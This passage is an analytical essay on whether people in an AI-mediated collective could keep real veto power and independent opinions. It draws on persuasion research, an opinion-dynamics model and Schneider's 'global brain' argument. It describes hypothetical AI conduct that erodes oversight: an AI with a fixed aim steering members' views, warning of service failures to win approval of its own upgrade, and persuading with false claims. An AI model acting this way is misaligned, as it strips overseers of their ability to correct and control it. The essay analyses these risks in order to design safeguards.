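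Reviewers who understand proposals poorly also reject more good ones for each harmful one they stop. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, ten of them harmful, and human reviewers judge 55 percent of each kind correctly, about as well as people spotted fake hotel reviews. They would stop five or six harmful proposals and about 446 good ones, or roughly 81 good proposals for each harmful one. Reviewers who were right 90 percent of the time would stop nine harmful proposals and 99 good ones, or 11 for each harmful one. Members would soon lose patience with the less accurate reviewers, who might start approving everything.

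The reviewers could use other AI systems to help them understand the proposals. This would help most if those systems came from different developers and people could test them on problems with known answers. If the systems made the same mistakes as the proposer, the reviewers would become more confident without becoming more accurate.

They would also need access to the evidence, and competition gives companies a reason to withhold it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. That may well be a good reason, but anyone outside the company who had to approve or refuse a further acceleration would have to decide without that evidence. Access might not settle the matter either, since METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very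 uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence.

How much people would lose by refusing a risky step depends partly on whether their rivals also stop. If a refusal stops everyone, the only loss is the delay. If another collective goes ahead, the people who refused may fall permanently behind and still face the danger they voted against. Two collectives might both approve a risky step that each would prefer neither took, because each expects the other to take it. A veto would therefore work much better under an agreement that covered all the leading developers.

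The human members' freedom to refuse an upgrade also depends on what would happen if they did. If the collective runs the hospitals, farms and electricity supply, and its AI warns that they will fail without the upgrade, few people will vote against it. They could refuse more freely if they kept enough of these services running independently of the collective, though the spare capacity would be expensive and would look wasteful in years when nobody needed it.

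## Whether the human members would keep views of their own

Votes and vetoes protect the human members of a mindplex only if the members' views are their own. Members could have all the formal power they need and still approve everything the AI proposes, because it has persuaded them to want it.

The human members of a mindplex could lose their own views without anyone forcing them, because Goertzel's mediating AI would nudge their thoughts through their shared vocabulary. The nudging would continue for as long as they stayed connected, so its eventual effect on their views matters, even though people often ignore nudges.

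### What repeated nudging adds up to

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of how groups reach agreement. In each round, every person's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinions in the group. For a mindplex, the model needs only two opinions: the members' average view, m, and the collective's view, c. Each round, the members move a fraction a of the way toward the collective, and it moves a fraction b of the way toward them:

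new m = m + a(c − m)

new c = c + b(m − c)

Suppose the question is how tightly to restrict a new technology, on a scale from 0 to 100. The members start at 100 and the collective at 0, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.05. After one round the members are at 80 and the collective is at 5. After two rounds the members are at 65 and the collective is at 8.75. The gap shrinks by a quarter each round, and both sides converge on 20.

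The result follows because bm + ac stays the same in every round. The members' move adds ab(c − m) to it, and the collective's move subtracts the same amount. Once both sides hold the same view v, (a + b)v must equal the starting value of bm + ac. The members' starting views therefore have a weight in the final view of b/(a + b), which here is 0.05/0.25, or 20 percent.

Only the ratio of a to b affects this weight. If both were a tenth as large, agreement would take much longer, but the members' starting views would still count for 20 percent. Gentle nudging by the collective therefore protects the members' views only if the members can also move the collective easily.

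The members do worse if the collective has a fixed aim, as Goertzel's steward would. Suppose it also moves a fraction g of the way back toward that aim, F, in each round:

new c = c + b(m − c) + g(F − c)

The members' views stop changing only when they match the collective's. The members then no longer pull on the collective, so its view stops changing only when it reaches F. Both therefore end at F, and the members' starting views have no effect on the final result. This is true however large b is and however small g is, as long as g is above zero.

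The table shows the members' view when F is 0 and g is 0.05. In the last column, they also move 5 percent of the way back toward their starting view in each round.

| Rounds | Collective has no fixed aim | Collective has a fixed aim | Both sides have an anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 24.5 | 22.2 | 35.2 |
| 50 | 20.0 | 3.9 | 33.3 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 0.6 | 33.3 |

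After ten rounds, the members could hardly tell from their own views whether the collective had a fixed aim. Even a collective with a fixed aim would have moved from 0 to 14 by then, so the members might reasonably believe that their views were influencing it.

Real opinions aren't single numbers, and people who feel pressured sometimes hold their views more firmly. But the model shows what to look for in the evidence: how much an AI changes people's views, how much they change its views, and whether anything draws people back toward what they originally thought.

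### How far an AI can move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues and spent about eight hours researching them. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

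The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. Those 43 still moved opinions 4.1 points less than the AI did.

The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when the AI was giving them false ones.

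This is a problem for mindplexes in particular, which would by design have the speed and volume that gave the AI its advantage.

However, among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. So people seem to drift back toward their earlier views, presumably because of their friends, their reading and their own experience. They might do so less in a permanent link, where the AI could repeat its arguments before their effect faded and would be talking to their friends too.

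Nobody knows how much repetition would add. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with an older model remained after a month. Suppose someone has one such conversation a month, each adds the same amount, and 40 percent of the total survives until the next. The shift in their views would then level off at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. More frequent conversations would leave less time for the effect to fade.

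The closest test of constant nudging had a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

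*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly finds no evidence of superhuman persuasion in the real world, although every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to AI.

These findings are reassuring about chatbots, but less so about a mindplex. The covert chatbot had to wait for its user to raise the subject. A mediating AI would help decide what everyone discusses, and it could argue openly, because members would expect it to share its ideas. It would also already have members' attention, which political campaigns struggle to get.

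People may also make themselves less influential by not arguing back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less, because they assumed it couldn't change its mind, and they were more likely to change their own. In a mindplex this assumption could make itself true, since the collective can't learn from unspoken objections.

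Banning the AI from trying to persuade anyone wouldn't solve the problem. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, which was not detectably less than the reduction from an AI told to persuade. Few people would object to an AI changing minds this way. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Someone who changes their mind for good reasons still has a view of their own. But the human members of a mindplex are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes, and they can't do that if they take its false claims for good reasons.

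### Whether people who use AI become more alike

Members might also become more alike just by writing and thinking with the same AI, without anyone trying to persuade them. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes several controlled experiments that suggest this. In one, people who could draw on AI-generated ideas wrote better stories, but the stories were more similar. Essays and lists of ideas also became more alike when people had an AI's help.

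Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that AI can change what a text argues as well as its style. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use an AI. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that took no side. But people chose how much to use the AI, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

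A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021 and had models from three companies revise them, using the same expert feedback that the students had received. The students had made small changes in various directions, while the models made large changes in much the same direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for them. A model's grammar edit reversed the premise, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

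The student's opinion hadn't changed, but a collective that received it through this model would get the argument backwards. Members could therefore keep their own views and still lose influence over the collective.

It is harder to tell whether whole populations are becoming more alike. Researchers often convert texts into vectors and measure how similar the vectors are on average. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that one common version of this measure mostly tracks text length. By this measure, conservatives on Reddit, but not liberals, had appeared to sound more alike after late 2022. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length and still got 81 percent of the difference between the two groups. In the same check, text length fully explained an apparent convergence on technical question-and-answer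 sites after ChatGPT's release. With a better measure, the two political camps did converge, but they stopped before ChatGPT existed.

People can write alike and still hold different opinions. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made the style more uniform but left the core content the same. But *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites experiments in which biased writing suggestions changed both what people wrote and what they believed afterward.

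There is good evidence that people produce more similar work when they use the same AI for the same task, and much weaker evidence that AI has made whole populations think alike. People in these studies can also close the program and write alone, which a member who thinks in the collective's vocabulary all day would have fewer chances to do.

### A collective that nobody designed

Goertzel's mindplex has an AI at its center that people could at least identify. Susan Schneider thinks people may become part of a much less orderly collective. The argument in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* has four premises:

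1. AI improves until at least one system is "hyperintelligent". Such a system is either a superintelligence or a "savant", which far exceeds humans in some ways but has serious weaknesses in others.
2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain. It operates across the internet, includes or works with the leading apps and search engines, and adapts as its parts interact.
3. People become nodes in this system by connecting to it.
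4. If all of this happens, the connected people are part of a global brain.

Schneider thinks the first premise is already true, because today's language models are savants. She thinks the third is true as well. A beach camera is a one-way node, since it sends information and receives none. Someone scrolling through social media is a two-way node, even without a brain implant, because the platform learns what holds their attention and uses that to choose what they see next. Schneider is unsure about the second premise, since a global brain could have capacities that nobody has noticed, but she expects it to come true within five to ten years if it hasn't already.

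The fourth premise is easier to doubt. Drivers and a navigation app also influence each other, because the app estimates traffic from the drivers' speeds and its directions change their routes. Few people would say the drivers are part of the app. But Schneider needs only a weak sense of "part". Her global brain doesn't have to be conscious, so it could exist without being a mindplex. It could still shape people's opinions, because that depends on the two-way influence, not on what anyone calls it.

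Schneider's main worry is what she calls the AI megasystem control problem. Companies try to make their own products safe, but those products increasingly interact with their rivals' products. Together they may behave in ways that no company intended and that no company has the authority to correct. Schneider compares checking each product separately to studying a single bird to explain a flock. Even experts may be unable to say where such a system begins and ends, because one app can serve several networks, some of which may be secret. People might not know which systems they belong to, or how many.

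In the opinion model's terms, a collective like this could have a fixed aim that nobody chose, such as keeping people's attention. Its members couldn't vote to change the aim, and they would have nobody to complain to about it. A mindplex built deliberately might be safer in this respect, because its members would know which AI was influencing them and what its stated goals were. But they would probably keep using other AI services, so the mindplex could still become part of a larger system that nobody controls.

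### Protecting independent opinion

Judging by the model, members most need an anchor outside the mindplex. In the last column of the table, a fairly weak anchor lets them settle at 33 instead of 0 and holds the collective at 17. Independent newspapers, universities and friendships could provide one, but a newspaper that gets its articles from the mindplex's AI could not. Outside information can even undo an AI's influence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), later corrections reversed the effect of an AI that had argued for conspiracy theories. An anchor can also hold people to a mistake, so they need access to independent evidence more than loyalty to their old opinions.

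#### The right to disconnect

Members could also spend less time connected. If this halved a to 0.1 in the example where both sides have an anchor, the members would settle at 50 and the collective at 25. Without an anchor, they would still end up at 0, but it would take longer.

A right to disconnect would have to be practical as well as legal. Schneider points out that someone whose office edits documents in Google Docs can't really opt out, because they need it to do their work. France has had a legal right to disconnect from work messages since 2017, but an employee who uses it may still miss decisions colleagues make in the evening.

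People who disconnect also take their opinions with them. Suppose 40 of 100 members oppose a plan and 30 of those 40 disconnect. Opposition falls from 40 percent to 14 percent without anyone changing their mind, and the collective looks more united.

Temporary breaks for members chosen at random would avoid this. If 70 percent of connected members supported a plan but only 40 percent of those on a break did, the connection probably caused much of the difference. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points. The comparison wouldn't show whether the connected members were better informed or just under more pressure, but it would show which plans to investigate. Members on a break should keep their votes.

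#### Rival vocabularies

Competing vocabulary servers would prevent any one AI from setting everyone's language. But in the model, when two collectives pull equally hard toward different fixed aims, members without an anchor end up midway between those aims, whatever views they started with. Members gain influence only if they can switch to the server they prefer and the servers have to compete for them.

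The rivals would also have to be genuinely different. Abdulhai and colleagues tested models from three companies, and all of them moved the student essays in much the same direction. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several specialized assistants might expose writers to a wider range of ideas than one general assistant, but could also distract them.

#### Records of influence

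A mindplex could record what members believed before and after each exchange, and which arguments they heard in between. Auditors could then estimate a and b and find out whether the collective ever changes its mind. Members might also become more careful if they knew what the AI was trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a notice that disclosed a chatbot's persuasive intent and exact instructions, and found that it reduced persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a small amount of education helps.

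These records could be misused, since they would show which arguments work on whom. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts partly because someone could use transcripts labeled with their effects to train more persuasive AI. An independent body would have to hold the records and keep them from the mediating AI.

#### A speed limit

Hackenburg and colleagues' results also support limiting the AI to writing no more, and no faster, than a person does. The AI could still do harm, because it would still be about as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater and could talk to everyone at once. The limit would also remove much of the rich communication that was supposed to make a mindplex better than an ordinary discussion.

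### The comparison with social groups

Goertzel replies to such worries that a mindplex need not restrict people more than a social group does, and he is partly right. Nobody forms opinions alone, and a child who grows up in a strict sect may have less independence than a member of a well-run mindplex. Parts always lose some freedom when they form a whole, as cells do in a body and people do in a community. Schneider calls this lost freedom "dissolvence." A mindplex might also introduce people to ideas that their own group never mentions.

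But most people belong to several groups. Someone might go to church, belong to a trade union and play for a football club, hear different opinions in each, and leave one without losing the others. They can also argue with the people who influence them, who talk no faster than they do. In a global mindplex, the same AI would take part in the conversations at all three. Goertzel's comparison is therefore much more convincing for a mindplex of a few thousand people than for one that includes everybody, as his proposed guardian would.
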